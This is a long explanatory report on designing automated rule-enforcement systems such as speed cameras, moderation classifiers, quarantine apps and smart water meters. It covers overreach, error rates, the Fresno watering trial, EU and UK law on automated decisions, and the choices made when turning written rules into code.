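# Designing AI systems that enforce rules on the public without overreach

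## What automated enforcement is and what counts as overreach

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to detect a breach of a rule, identify the person responsible, or decide and impose the penalty. Speed cameras are the most familiar kind. The term also covers the classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) that social media companies use to find and remove posts, and the phone apps that some governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic to check that people in quarantine had stayed at home. Many of these systems only select cases for a person to review, but *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that for some offences, detection, identification and punishment can all happen without human involvement.

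### One car, six stages

When a car passes a roadside camera in England at 38 mph where the limit is 30, enforcement has six stages: rule, detection, identification, decision, penalty and appeal.

A police officer enforcing a 30 mph limit at the roadside knows the limit, but also the time of day, that it is raining and that there is a school across the road. A speed camera stores only the trigger speed that somebody entered.

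Automation most obviously changes detection. A camera can measure every passing car all day, while an officer sees a small share of the traffic for part of a shift. Police forces in England and Wales, excluding London's Metropolitan Police, recorded 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024, and cameras detected 98% of them, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026). Similarly, a classifier can scan each online post as it goes up, while a human moderator works through a queue of complaints.

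An officer can identify a driver by stopping the car and talking to them, but a camera records only the number plate. The police therefore look up the registered keeper and send a notice within 14 days, and the keeper must say who was driving. Devon and Cornwall Police's *Notice of Intended Prosecution* warns that withholding this information is itself an offence.

Then a person or a system has to decide what to do about the breach. The British government's guide *Speeding penalties* lists a verbal warning as an option for an officer who stops a driver. It lists no such option for drivers caught by camera, although police staff still judge whether each case suits a fixed penalty, and they cancel some. On an online platform, a human moderator reads the post and the conversation around it, and judges whether "I'll kill you" was a threat or a joke between friends. A classifier gives the post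 a score, and the platform acts if the score is above some threshold.

The minimum penalty for speeding is £100 and three points on the driving licence, whether an officer or a camera caught the driver, and the police may offer a speed awareness course instead. But a driver stopped at the roadside learns of the offence at once and can explain, while one caught by a camera may learn of it two weeks later and have trouble remembering the journey.

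To appeal, the driver pleads not guilty and goes to court, where the fine can rise to £1,000, or £2,500 for speeding on a motorway. An officer who stopped the car could testify about what happened. In a camera case the evidence is a photograph and a measurement, and Avon and Somerset Police publish certificates showing how they calibrate their cameras. Nott argues in *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* that by this stage the practical burden has moved to the vehicle's owner, who has to notice the error, gather proof and wait for somebody to review it.

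### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers call "no more than 50 km/h" a rule and "drive with due care" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to interpret and apply. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, added that rules are preferable where the same dispute keeps coming up, because lawmakers can work out the answer once for all the later cases. Traffic is a good example of such an area.

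Rules are also much easier to automate than standards, which call for judgement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators think only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that a provision calling for judgement needs a human. Standards can cause problems even without automation. Montana once replaced its numerical speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* recounts that much litigation followed, and that the state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of what they had to do.

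The difference between rules and standards is one of degree. Korobkin gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who was avoiding a collision or taking a sick friend to hospital, the limit is still a rule, but a less pure one. If officials enforce it rarely or at random, it has become a standard. After decades of patchy enforcement by officers, a limit may have come to mean, in practice, something like "don't drive much faster than is sensible here". A camera that triggers at a fixed speed turns it back into a rule without any change to the wording of the law.

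Discretion, an enforcer's freedom to decide whether and how to act on a breach, accounted for the difference between the rules as written and the rules as enforced. Enforcers let some breaches go out of mercy and others because money was limited. In *Police Discretion*, adapted from a talk he gave in 1963 while working for the Chicago police, Herman Goldstein described a city councillor who kept complaining about cars at expired parking meters. The city manager told him that the city could assign one officer to all the meters and miss most violations, or one officer to each meter and miss almost none, and that the council could choose between them through its budget.

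*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that most laws took shape in anticipation of only partial enforcement. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes what could replace it, a regime of "perfect enforcement" in which AI systems discover and penalise even the most minor infractions. Traffic policing is still far from that. Home Office figures for England and Wales outside London work out at about one recorded motoring offence per 100,000 vehicle miles, which is very unlikely to be all of them. But a fine that seemed about right when few offenders paid it may be far too high once most do.

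Discretion also has drawbacks. Joseph Goldstein, in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process* (reprinted 1998), observed that police decisions not to act largely set the outer limit of law enforcement, and that hardly anybody sees or reviews them. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), a study of American local ordinances, defines enforcement discretion as the degree to which a citizen's exposure depends on an official's choice rather than the citizen's own conduct, which makes it seem less like mercy. A speed camera applies the same trigger to every driver. That consistency is a real advantage, and it must be weighed against the case Hartzog and colleagues make for deliberately keeping some inefficiency.

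### The forms of overreach

Overreach means punishing people who did not break the rule, punishing conduct the rule was not meant to cover, or using the system for a purpose other than the rule's.

Suppose a thief copies Anna's number plate on to another grey hatchback and drives it past a camera while she is at work. The notice then goes to Anna, who is the wrong person. This can also happen without any crime. Avon and Somerset Police tell people who have sold a car that they may still get notices, because their details stay on the licensing agency's record until the agency receives the new owner's details and updates its database. Nott describes a Florida man who reportedly received a citation for illegally passing a stopped school bus, although he was not in the area and did not own the scooter in the picture.

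Suppose Ben pulls into a bus lane to let an ambulance through, and a camera fines him for it. He did drive in the bus lane, but nobody who wrote the rule wanted him to block the ambulance, so the system has punished the wrong conduct. A real case from New York, also in Nott's account, is harder to classify. On two routes, AI cameras meant to catch drivers blocking bus lanes produced about 3,800 tickets in error, and over 870 of those went to cars that were parked legally. The cameras identified the right cars, though one could call the owners of the legally parked ones the wrong people, since they had broken no rule. The transit agency traced the fault to programming and mapping, so checking the number-plate reader would not have revealed it.

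An enforcement system can overreach by being used for the wrong purpose. Suppose a city installs plate-reading cameras to enforce a clean-air zone, and the police later search the log for everyone who drove to a protest. Every reading may be correct, so greater accuracy wouldn't fix the problem and would probably make it worse.

Ben's fine comes from a specification gap, a difference between what a rule's makers meant and what the coded rule does. Such a gap can open at any stage, including the penalty. In 2023 Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras caught drivers who had committed offences, but the system wrongly gave them double demerit points. The doubling is itself a rule, and the software applied it to offences it didn't cover. Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* reports that the state's transport minister blamed a design fault that affected only the doubling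 and said the fines themselves were correct, which contradicts the headline. The error still led to 626 incorrect licence suspensions, according to Mulach's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong*.

The code that enforces a rule may deliberately differ from the written text. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system that calls balls and strikes, documents such a difference in a case where the written rule was clear. If the people responsible for the rule wanted the coded version, this report does not count the difference as a specification gap, however large it is.

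Many gaps start with the proxy, the measurable event that a system treats as a breach. A radar reading above the limit is a very close proxy for speeding, though equipment can go wrong. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Transport announced an anomaly in a small proportion of the variable speed cameras on England's motorways and major A-roads. An unanswered phone alert is a poor proxy for having left home during quarantine, because the person may be asleep or in the shower, or their phone battery may be flat.

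### Counting the errors

A false positive is a case that the system flags or punishes as a breach when there was none. A false negative is a real breach that it misses. The base rate is the share of real breaches among all the cases the system examines. Precision is the share of flagged or punished cases that were real breaches:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

A true positive is a real breach that the system flagged. For someone who receives a penalty notice, the measure that matters is precision, the proportion of such notices that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate of real breaches. If the system wrongly flags the same proportion of innocent cases everywhere, a larger share of its flags will be false where real breaches are rarer.

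Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is a much worse guide. Where breaches are rare, a system can score very well by flagging almost nothing. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the error measures that eight platforms had to publish for the second half of 2025 under the European Union's Digital Services Act. For user content, YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9%, precision of 86% and recall (the share of real breaches that the system catches) of 0.15%. If all three numbers describe the same set of cases, only about 1% of those cases were breaches, so the system could miss nearly all of them and still be right almost 99% of the time. YouTube may also have filled in the form wrongly. The platforms calculate these numbers themselves, and the researchers found many other defects in the reports.

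Precision also depends on where in the process one measures it. In *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025)), the state's auditor followed the phone and seatbelt cameras through 2024:

| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million |
| Assessments that the camera company's staff reviewed | 2.7 million |
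| Potential offences that the state revenue office reviewed | 137,000 |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 |

About 5% of the AI's flags passed the first human check, and about 83% of those led to fines. These are not true precision figures, because they count a flag as correct when a reviewer agrees with it. The 5% is not a scandal, since the auditor explains that the large number of first reviews allows more checking of the AI while its accuracy improves. A flag of that quality justifies having a person look at the photograph, but it would not justify a fine on its own. The arrangement therefore depends on the reviewers, and *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) cautions that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

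### Traffic, content and quarantine

Traffic enforcement is the mildest of the three fields that supply most of the evidence on overreach. Public authorities write the rules, the usual penalty is small and fixed, and drivers can dispute it in an independent court.

In content moderation, a private company typically does all of these jobs, at least at first. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Penalties range from hiding a post to closing an account, which is a nuisance for most people but costs some of them income. Users appeal first to the platform. EU users have appealed 165 million decisions to platforms since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30%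 of them. Users can also go to court or to an out-of-court settlement body, but those bodies reviewed only a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each decision, held 3.8 billion statements from a 180-day period when it was consulted in September 2026, with 43% marked as fully automated. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a monthly re-aggregation of the same records, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month. By comparison, the eight social media platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined accounted for 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. The automated share may also be unreliable because platforms apply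 the label themselves. X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated even though they followed the posts almost instantly.

Quarantine monitoring was harsher. The rule itself confined people to their homes, and a breach could bring a police visit, a fine or, in some countries, prosecution. Governments made the rules by emergency order, often in a hurry. Appeal routes varied by country, and an appeal that takes a month is little help against a two-week confinement. Governments never pooled their records of these decisions as the EU pools moderation decisions, so there is no good overall count.

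### Enforcement as power

The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) offers a way to think about all three fields together. His "automatic authorities" are automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He measures this power by its degree (how large and robust its effects on a person are), its scope (how much of the person's life it touches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same holder). Automation tends to increase all three. On degree, Lazar observes that making a penalty more likely gives it more weight in people's decisions, just as making it more severe does. A city that replaces occasional patrols with cameras therefore gives drivers a stronger reason not to speed, even if the fine stays at £100.

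When a machine only applies rules that people programmed into it, Lazar attributes the power to the people who put it in place. He asks whether they use it for justified ends, whether they use it in the right way (consistently, with reasons that those affected can understand, and with a chance to contest the outcome), and whether they are the right people to hold it. He thinks good results are not enough, because power over others raises objections from freedom, equality and collective self-determination that good results may outweigh but cannot fully answer. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reject that argument and still want people to be able to contest decisions, because complaints help operators discover errors, such as an incorrect map of bus lanes.

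The question of who decides is the easiest to overlook. Lazar illustrates it with the phone apps for COVID-19 contact tracing. To work properly on Android phones and iPhones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not add to the tracing that health workers were doing by hand. Lazar leaves open whether they chose the right balance, but he objects that the two companies made a decision that belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

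## Deciding which rules to automate and how much of the process

Before designing an enforcement system, someone has to decide whether to automate and, if so, at which of the six stages a person should take over from the machine. In Modesto, California, a person took over early. Each morning the city's red-light cameras had about 40 cases ready for a police officer, Steve Silva, who spent a few hours checking the photographs and told a journalist that he rejected about 20% of them. Hartzog and colleagues use his routine to illustrate their theory of how to automate safely. A city could also let the machine send warnings and leave fines to people, or automate everything except the appeal.

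### Effects on crashes

The best evidence for automation comes from speed cameras. The College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, a guide for British police, summarises a review that pooled 51 studies from more than a dozen countries. Sites with cameras had 19% fewer collisions than sites without them, and 21% fewer severe or fatal ones. The share of vehicles over the limit fell by 52%, although average speed fell by only 7%. The reviewers did not check for publication bias (favourable results being published more often), and the College advises caution about the exact figures because the studies differed so much in quality and setting. For the same reason, a Cochrane review of 35 studies, *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, did not pool its results and instead gave a range of 8% to 49% fewer crashes near the cameras.

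New York has the largest camera programme in the United States. The city switched on its 2,000 or so cameras gradually between 2014 and 2023, which let Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck (2025), in *Can speed cameras make streets safer?*, compare the change in crashes where a camera had just arrived with the change over the same months elsewhere. Collisions fell by an average of 5% a month and injuries by 2.5%, which compound over seven months to the 30% and 16% declines they report. Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025), a news release about the work, notes that the cameras stood only in school zones and that the collision data came from police reports, which miss some crashes.

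NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports a 14% fall in crashes, about half the other study's figure, for 1,800 of the same city's cameras between 2019 and 2021. The two teams studied different years with different methods, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Location matters too. *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions* reports that cameras in Barcelona cut injury collisions by 27% after two years, but had no effect on arterial roads. The type of camera also matters. SWOV's *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?* summarises studies in which average-speed checks, which time a car between two points, cut serious and fatal crashes by 56%, compared with 21% for ordinary cameras. This may be because drivers can't just brake for the camera and speed up again.

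The evidence on red-light cameras is weaker. Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, pooled 38 studies and found 20% fewer injury crashes and 24% fewer right-angle crashes, but 19% more rear-end crashes, since some drivers brake hard when the light changes. Only five of the studies had a low risk of bias. A common problem is regression to the mean. Cities tend to put cameras at junctions that have just had a bad year, and crashes there would probably have fallen the next year anyway. The studies that corrected for this tended to find smaller falls in right-angle injury crashes.

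Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks*, used 12 years of police accident data to study what happened when Houston's voters had the city's red-light cameras switched off. They found that the cameras had changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence that they had reduced total accidents or injuries. Gallagher told the American Economic Association that cameras could still work at junctions where cars hit each other side-on year after year, but he would rather change the junction, for example by building a roundabout. A city deciding whether to automate a rule should also consider changing the road. Newer cars may improve the case for cameras. *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras* calculates that the rise in rear-end crashes from cameras shrinks as more vehicles brake automatically.

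### Consistency and roadside stops

A camera also spares drivers an encounter with the police. American officers often use minor traffic offences as a pretext to stop drivers and look for evidence of something else. These stops affect racial groups unequally and are sometimes fatal. Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues argue that cameras can make roads safer without that risk, but they counted collisions and injuries, not police stops. A police force that installs cameras can still stop just as many cars.

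The case for consistency also needs qualifying. A camera treats every passing car alike, but someone chose which street to put it on. Engstrom (2024) argues in *The Automated State* that government automation both causes and cures error and bias, so every horror story has a matching success story. He traces most of the debate to the old question in psychology of whether expert judgement or a formula makes better decisions. The useful comparison is therefore between a particular machine and the officers it would replace, including their biases in whom they let off.

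### Penalties written for patchy enforcement

Hartzog and colleagues assume that lawmakers expected patchy enforcement and set rules and penalties accordingly. Automation cuts the cost of each extra case to almost nothing, which encourages more cases. In an earlier experiment, members of the same group found that a system that measured speed continuously could have issued a typical driver more than 500 tickets in an hour's trip on a commuting route with at most two police cars.

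They propose a conservation principle, under which whoever automates one part of enforcement should keep or add a proportionate amount of inefficiency in another. For example, people should review what cameras flag and hear appeals against decisions made by software. Legal limits can also provide the inefficiency, as when police need authorisation before they put a tracker on a car. They even want lawmakers to leave room for some countermeasures against surveillance, such as masks that defeat facial recognition.

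The word "proportionate" suggests more precision than the theory offers, because nobody has a unit for inefficiency, and the paper accepts that where to put it depends on context. The paper also groups together measures with very different effects. Officer Silva's morning check removed cases with a blurred photograph or a doubtful violation, so it protected people who may have done nothing wrong. Iowa City instead passed an ordinance that bars camera tickets unless an officer is present, sees the offence and issues the ticket on the spot. That removes good cases along with bad ones and comes close to a ban. Of the two measures, only a check like Silva's does much to reduce overreach.

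One reply is that patchy enforcement is itself unfair because the penalty depends on luck or an officer's choice. Hartzog and colleagues concede that preserving police discretion preserves its problems. Friction can be unfair too. Engstrom warns that well-off people exploit procedural safeguards more readily than poor people do, and contesting a parking ticket takes a lot of free time. On this view, lawmakers should lower a fine that is too high once every offender pays it, and amend a rule that catches harmless conduct.

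If a breach carries a $50 fine and a 0.4% chance of punishment, the average fine per breach is 20 cents. A machine that catches every breach raises that average to $50, which is 250 times as much, without anyone having voted for an increase. Cutting the fine to 20 cents would restore the old average, but hardly anyone would want that, because 20 cents was never much of a deterrent. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much compliance they wanted in the first place. Hartzog and colleagues infer, but do not document, that legislators set penalties with patchy enforcement in mind. In some cases a legislature may have meant a rule to be obeyed but lacked the money to enforce it.

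Lawmakers may have a political reason not to sort this out in advance. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". The strict text satisfies activists, while the lax enforcement, which is harder to observe, spares the larger number of moderate voters. His example is a Maryland motorway where a driver who kept to the 55 mph limit would risk being hit from behind. When automation ends the compromise, the voters who benefited from it notice the rule.

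### The Fresno experiment

Economists studied the enforcement of watering limits in Fresno, California. Since the mid-1990s, the city had restricted outdoor watering in summer to three nights a week, and five part-time inspectors enforced the rule. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households broke it at least once, and the city sanctioned 0.4% of the violations. Yet every single-family home had a smart meter that sent in a reading every 15 minutes.

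*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) analyses 88,904 households in a randomised trial that the researchers ran with the city from July to September 2018. A lottery placed 45% of the households in a control group, which kept the water cops and the normal fines, and divided the rest equally among eleven other groups. Nine of those groups had automated enforcement, with one of three thresholds (300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour during banned hours) and one of three levels of fine (normal, half or a quarter). The other two kept the water cops but had lower fines. The city sanctioned only the first violation in any month. The normal schedule was a warning the first time, then a $50 fine, then $100. Each household got a letter in advance explaining its method of enforcement and its fines.

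| Outcome | Water cops, normal fines | Automated enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Households fined during the trial | 0.1% | about 14% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Households complaining in a given month | 0.12% | about 0.9% |

Automation also cut water use by 2.9%. The effect grew from 1.5% in July to 4% in September, and a smaller saving continued into the autumn, after the trial ended. Browne and colleagues estimate that a citywide programme would have saved 174 million gallons over the three months.

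They report that the number of households calling the water department rose by 654%, and that complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%. The figures in their main results table imply smaller increases, of about 560% and 640%. Either way, fewer than one household in a hundred complained in a given month, but Fresno still stopped issuing penalties for the first 12 days of August so that staff could catch up with the calls. Residents also called their council members, some of whom spoke of "Big Brother". The city suspended fines the day after the trial ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to lower the maximum fine from $200 to $100, allow more hours of watering, raise the threshold to 400 gallons an hour and forbid fines based on meter readings, so enforcement went back to the city's water cops.

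The complaints are a poor measure of injustice. Automation cut water use by about the same percentage in rich and poor neighbourhoods, but wealthier households and heavy users made a disproportionate share of the calls. Some callers did have a point, because meters can't distinguish a lawn sprinkler from a bath and the city used heavy flow as a proxy for outdoor watering. Of the 1,370 complaints and disputes, 176 concerned filling, draining or using a pool, pond or spa, 22 callers said that somebody was stealing their water, and nine had moved out. Browne and colleagues describe the detection as perfect, but they define a violation as flow above the threshold in banned hours, so their claim covers only the proxy. Nobody checked how many of the fined households had been watering a lawn.

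The trial is also a rare test of the advice to lower the fine. Households facing a quarter of the normal fine saved about as much water as those facing the full amount, and complained about as much. People may hardly have noticed the difference because fines appeared only on the following month's bill. By contrast, each increase in the threshold brought fewer calls but also smaller water savings. In Fresno, then, what counted as a breach mattered more than the size of the fine. That supports the case for amending the rule, and casts doubt on the idea that a lower fine makes complete enforcement acceptable. However, the trial covered only one city and one summer, and results for a $50 fine may not hold for a heavier penalty such as a driving ban.

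Fresno might have done better to automate the process only up to sending the letter. Water use dropped sharply within two weeks of each notice, and for second and third violations it dropped before the fine appeared on the bill. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, since consumption had jumped just before each violation. Browne and colleagues also cite an experiment by West, Fairlie and others in which a city wrote to households that had exceeded a similar threshold, under a policy that never took effect. Those households cut their use by 31%. Both cities' letters mentioned fines, so a letter without the threat of a fine might have less effect.

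### What the law lets a machine decide

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A fine clearly has such effects. The GDPR makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Only the last is of much use for public enforcement, so the GDPR permits a fully automated fine if a legislature has approved it. When police process data to prosecute crimes, a separate directive applies a similar rule and requires at least a right to human intervention.

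A system may still fall under Article 22 even if a person clicks "approve" on its decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

Britain inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions by machine alone in most cases, provided that they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which would matter for a quarantine system that acted on test results. The Act counts a decision as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved in it.

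The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what a system is for. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, including using only a profile of someone to predict that they will commit a crime and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the postponed uses. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

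Many enforcement systems may fall outside these duties. The high-risk list covers police uses such as profiling suspects and assessing the reliability of evidence. A radar with a fixed trigger speed probably isn't AI under the Act. Engstrom sees this as a general problem with such laws, because a definition aimed at sophisticated machine learning misses the low-tech tools governments have used for decades, while a broad one covers nearly everything they do. He describes Michigan's MiDAS as a crude algorithm, yet it wrongly flagged thousands of people for unemployment fraud and gave them only a few days to respond. He expects the United States to settle most such questions through lawsuits under existing law rather than new statutes.

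### A checklist for choosing

A system can be lawful and still be a bad idea. Four questions help to sort the candidates:

| Question | Speed limit | Fresno's watering rule | Ban on threats in online posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule clear? | Yes, it is a number | Mostly: set nights, outdoor use only | No, it depends on context |
| Can a device measure the breach itself? | Yes | No, only total flow | No, only the words |
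| Can the authority undo the penalty? | A fine, yes; a driving ban, only in part | Yes, on a later bill | In part: the post can return, but late |
| How often do decent people break the rule? | Very often, by small margins | 68% of households in one summer | Probably seldom |

If the rule is unclear, or the device can only measure a proxy, the machine should only detect possible violations, and a person should decide whether the rule was broken. If the authority can't undo the penalty, a person should review the case before the penalty takes effect, because a successful appeal will come too late. The authority can automate more of the process when the penalty is a fine it can refund, provided it does refund fines issued in error.

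An agency can often estimate before launch how many violations a system will detect. Fresno could have predicted a large number of notices, because its own meter data for 2017 implied about 12,000 violations a day at the threshold it was about to adopt. A high number doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. In an American survey that Cohn and colleagues cite, 93.5% of drivers called running a red light unacceptable, yet almost 39% admitted having done it in the past month. People who break a rule they already accept may need only a warning. If most people who break a rule see nothing wrong with doing so, lawmakers should reconsider it before anyone automates its enforcement.

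## Turning a written rule into one a machine can apply

A speed limit is one of the clearest kinds of rule, but it still leaves a programmer with decisions that no lawmaker has made. Every sensor has some error, so a reading of 31 mph does not prove that a car was doing more than 30. The sensor might take a reading every second or every minute. If a driver stays above the limit for ten minutes, that could count as one offence or several hundred, and a brief dip below the limit halfway through might or might not start a new one. A driver who passes a sign for a lower limit may get a few seconds to slow down, or none. Some drivers also have a good reason to speed, such as a passenger having a heart attack.

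A police officer can answer questions about how a traffic rule applies as they come up. Someone has to answer them before a program starts enforcing the rule, and if nobody else does, the programmer will.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented at a Stanford conference in April 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti fitted a sensor to a car and recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. They then gave the data to 52 programmers, who each independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another was told to follow its intent, and a third received a more detailed written specification.

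Some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford blog post that quotes the paper at length. Ticketing every reading is how an hour's driving can lead to the 500 or more tickets that Hartzog and colleagues later wrote about. All the programmers had the same speeds and limits, so they differed only in how they read the law. They had to decide, for example, whether a series of readings above the limit was one offence or many, and whether speeding for longer was a worse offence. The data also included speeding that the driver could hardly have avoided, because the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

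Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could build in an exception for herself.

The programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). A professional contractor would probably have asked the client more questions. But contractors can only ask about choices they notice, and the researchers concluded that details that look minor to a programmer can change the outcome enormously. They therefore cautioned against leaving the coding of law to third parties, and wanted someone with rule-making authority to make these decisions. They also proposed that a body set standards for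 enforcement software and that outsiders be able to inspect the code. Harry Surden, the law professor who moderated the session, pointed out that tax-preparation software already involves many legal judgements by its designers, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

### One drive, three codings

An invented example shows how the counts differ. A car drives along a street for just under two minutes while a sensor records its speed every ten seconds. The car passes a sign that lowers the limit from 30 mph to 20 mph shortly before the 90-second reading.

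| Seconds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit (mph) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Speed (mph) | 29 | 31 | 32 | 30 | 31 | 34 | 36 | 35 | 29 | 28 | 23 | 20 |

Here are three ways to code the law that nobody may drive faster than the limit. Each is listed with the number of tickets it produces from this sensor and from a cheaper one that takes every second reading, starting at zero.

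| Coding | Reading every 10 seconds | Reading every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 8 | 4 |
| One ticket for each unbroken run of readings above the limit | 3 | 2 |
| As above, but ignoring excesses under 5 mph and the first 10 seconds after a change of limit | 1 | 1 |

Under the first coding, the number of tickets depends mostly on the sensor. A reading every second would produce about 80. The second coding varies much less, but the cheaper sensor still produces one ticket fewer because it misses the driver dropping back to 30 and counts two runs as one. The third produces the same number of tickets with both sensors, though only because somebody made up two numbers (5 mph and 10 seconds) that appear nowhere in the law.

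The programmer also has to code the penalty. At three points a ticket, the first program would put 24 points on a British driver's licence, twice the total that normally leads to a ban. That would usually be wrong, because when a driver commits several offences on the same occasion, British courts normally impose only the points for the worst one. A programmer who had read only the speed limit would have no reason to look for that provision, and one who found it would still have to decide what "the same occasion" means.

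### Writing the specification

A specification is a written description of what a program must do. For an enforcement system, it should set out the purpose of the rule, the elements of a breach, the exceptions, the evidence needed for each element, what happens when evidence is missing, and who decides each point that the law leaves open. Take the bus lane that Ben entered to let an ambulance through. Its purpose is to keep buses moving during the lane's operating hours. That sentence does no work in the code, but it gives people something to go back to when a case turns up that nobody had thought of. The rest might look like this:

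| What must be true | Evidence required | If the evidence is missing | Open choice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lane was legally in force | Signed order covering the street, date and hour; photographs of the signs | Issue no notices from this camera | Which defects in the signs stop enforcement | The council's chief lawyer |
| The car was driving in the lane | Two photographs with all four wheels inside the line | Drop the case | How many metres count | The head of traffic |
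| The car had no permit | That day's permit list | Wait for the list | How long to wait | The permit manager |
| No exception applied | Video from 15 seconds before to 15 seconds after | Drop the case | Which obstructions justify entering the lane | The councillor for transport |
| The notice names the right vehicle | Plate, make and colour match the register | Drop the case | Whether a new colour alone is a mismatch | The head of enforcement |

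In a real specification, the last column would hold people's names, with the date and reason for each decision. Each row can also become a set of tests later.

The elements of a rule should be things that a device can observe. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, an introduction to mathematical logic for lawyers, compare speed with driving. Speed is a good concept for a program because an instrument can measure it. Driving is a worse one because somebody waiting at a red light is still driving, despite having a speed of zero. A running engine doesn't prove that somebody is driving either, since a driver may be asleep in a parked vehicle with the air conditioning on.

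They also give an example that shows why missing evidence needs its own column. Suppose that anyone driving in an industrial area while it rains must keep to 35 km/h. Let P stand for "the driver is in an industrial area", Q for "it is raining" and R for "the speed is no more than 35 km/h". The rule is then

(P ∧ Q) → R

or in words, if P and Q are both true, R must be true as well. A driver outside the area complies whatever the weather, and so does a driver doing 30. The program needs to know about the rain only when a car is inside the area and going faster than 35.

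If the rain gauge is broken at that moment, the formula has no answer, but the program will still produce one if it reads the gauge's empty field as "no". This benefits the driver, because "no rain" means no breach. In the bus lane, the same default would read an empty permit field as "no permit", and a taxi driver whose record had failed to load would be fined. Moscow's quarantine app had a similarly harmful default, counting an unanswered request for a selfie as a breach. Whoever writes the specification should therefore check, for each element, who loses if the data never arrives. Rain is also partly a matter of judgement, as Joosten and Montoya García note. Very fine drizzle may or may not count, but once somebody has picked a threshold for the gauge, the program will apply it without further judgement.

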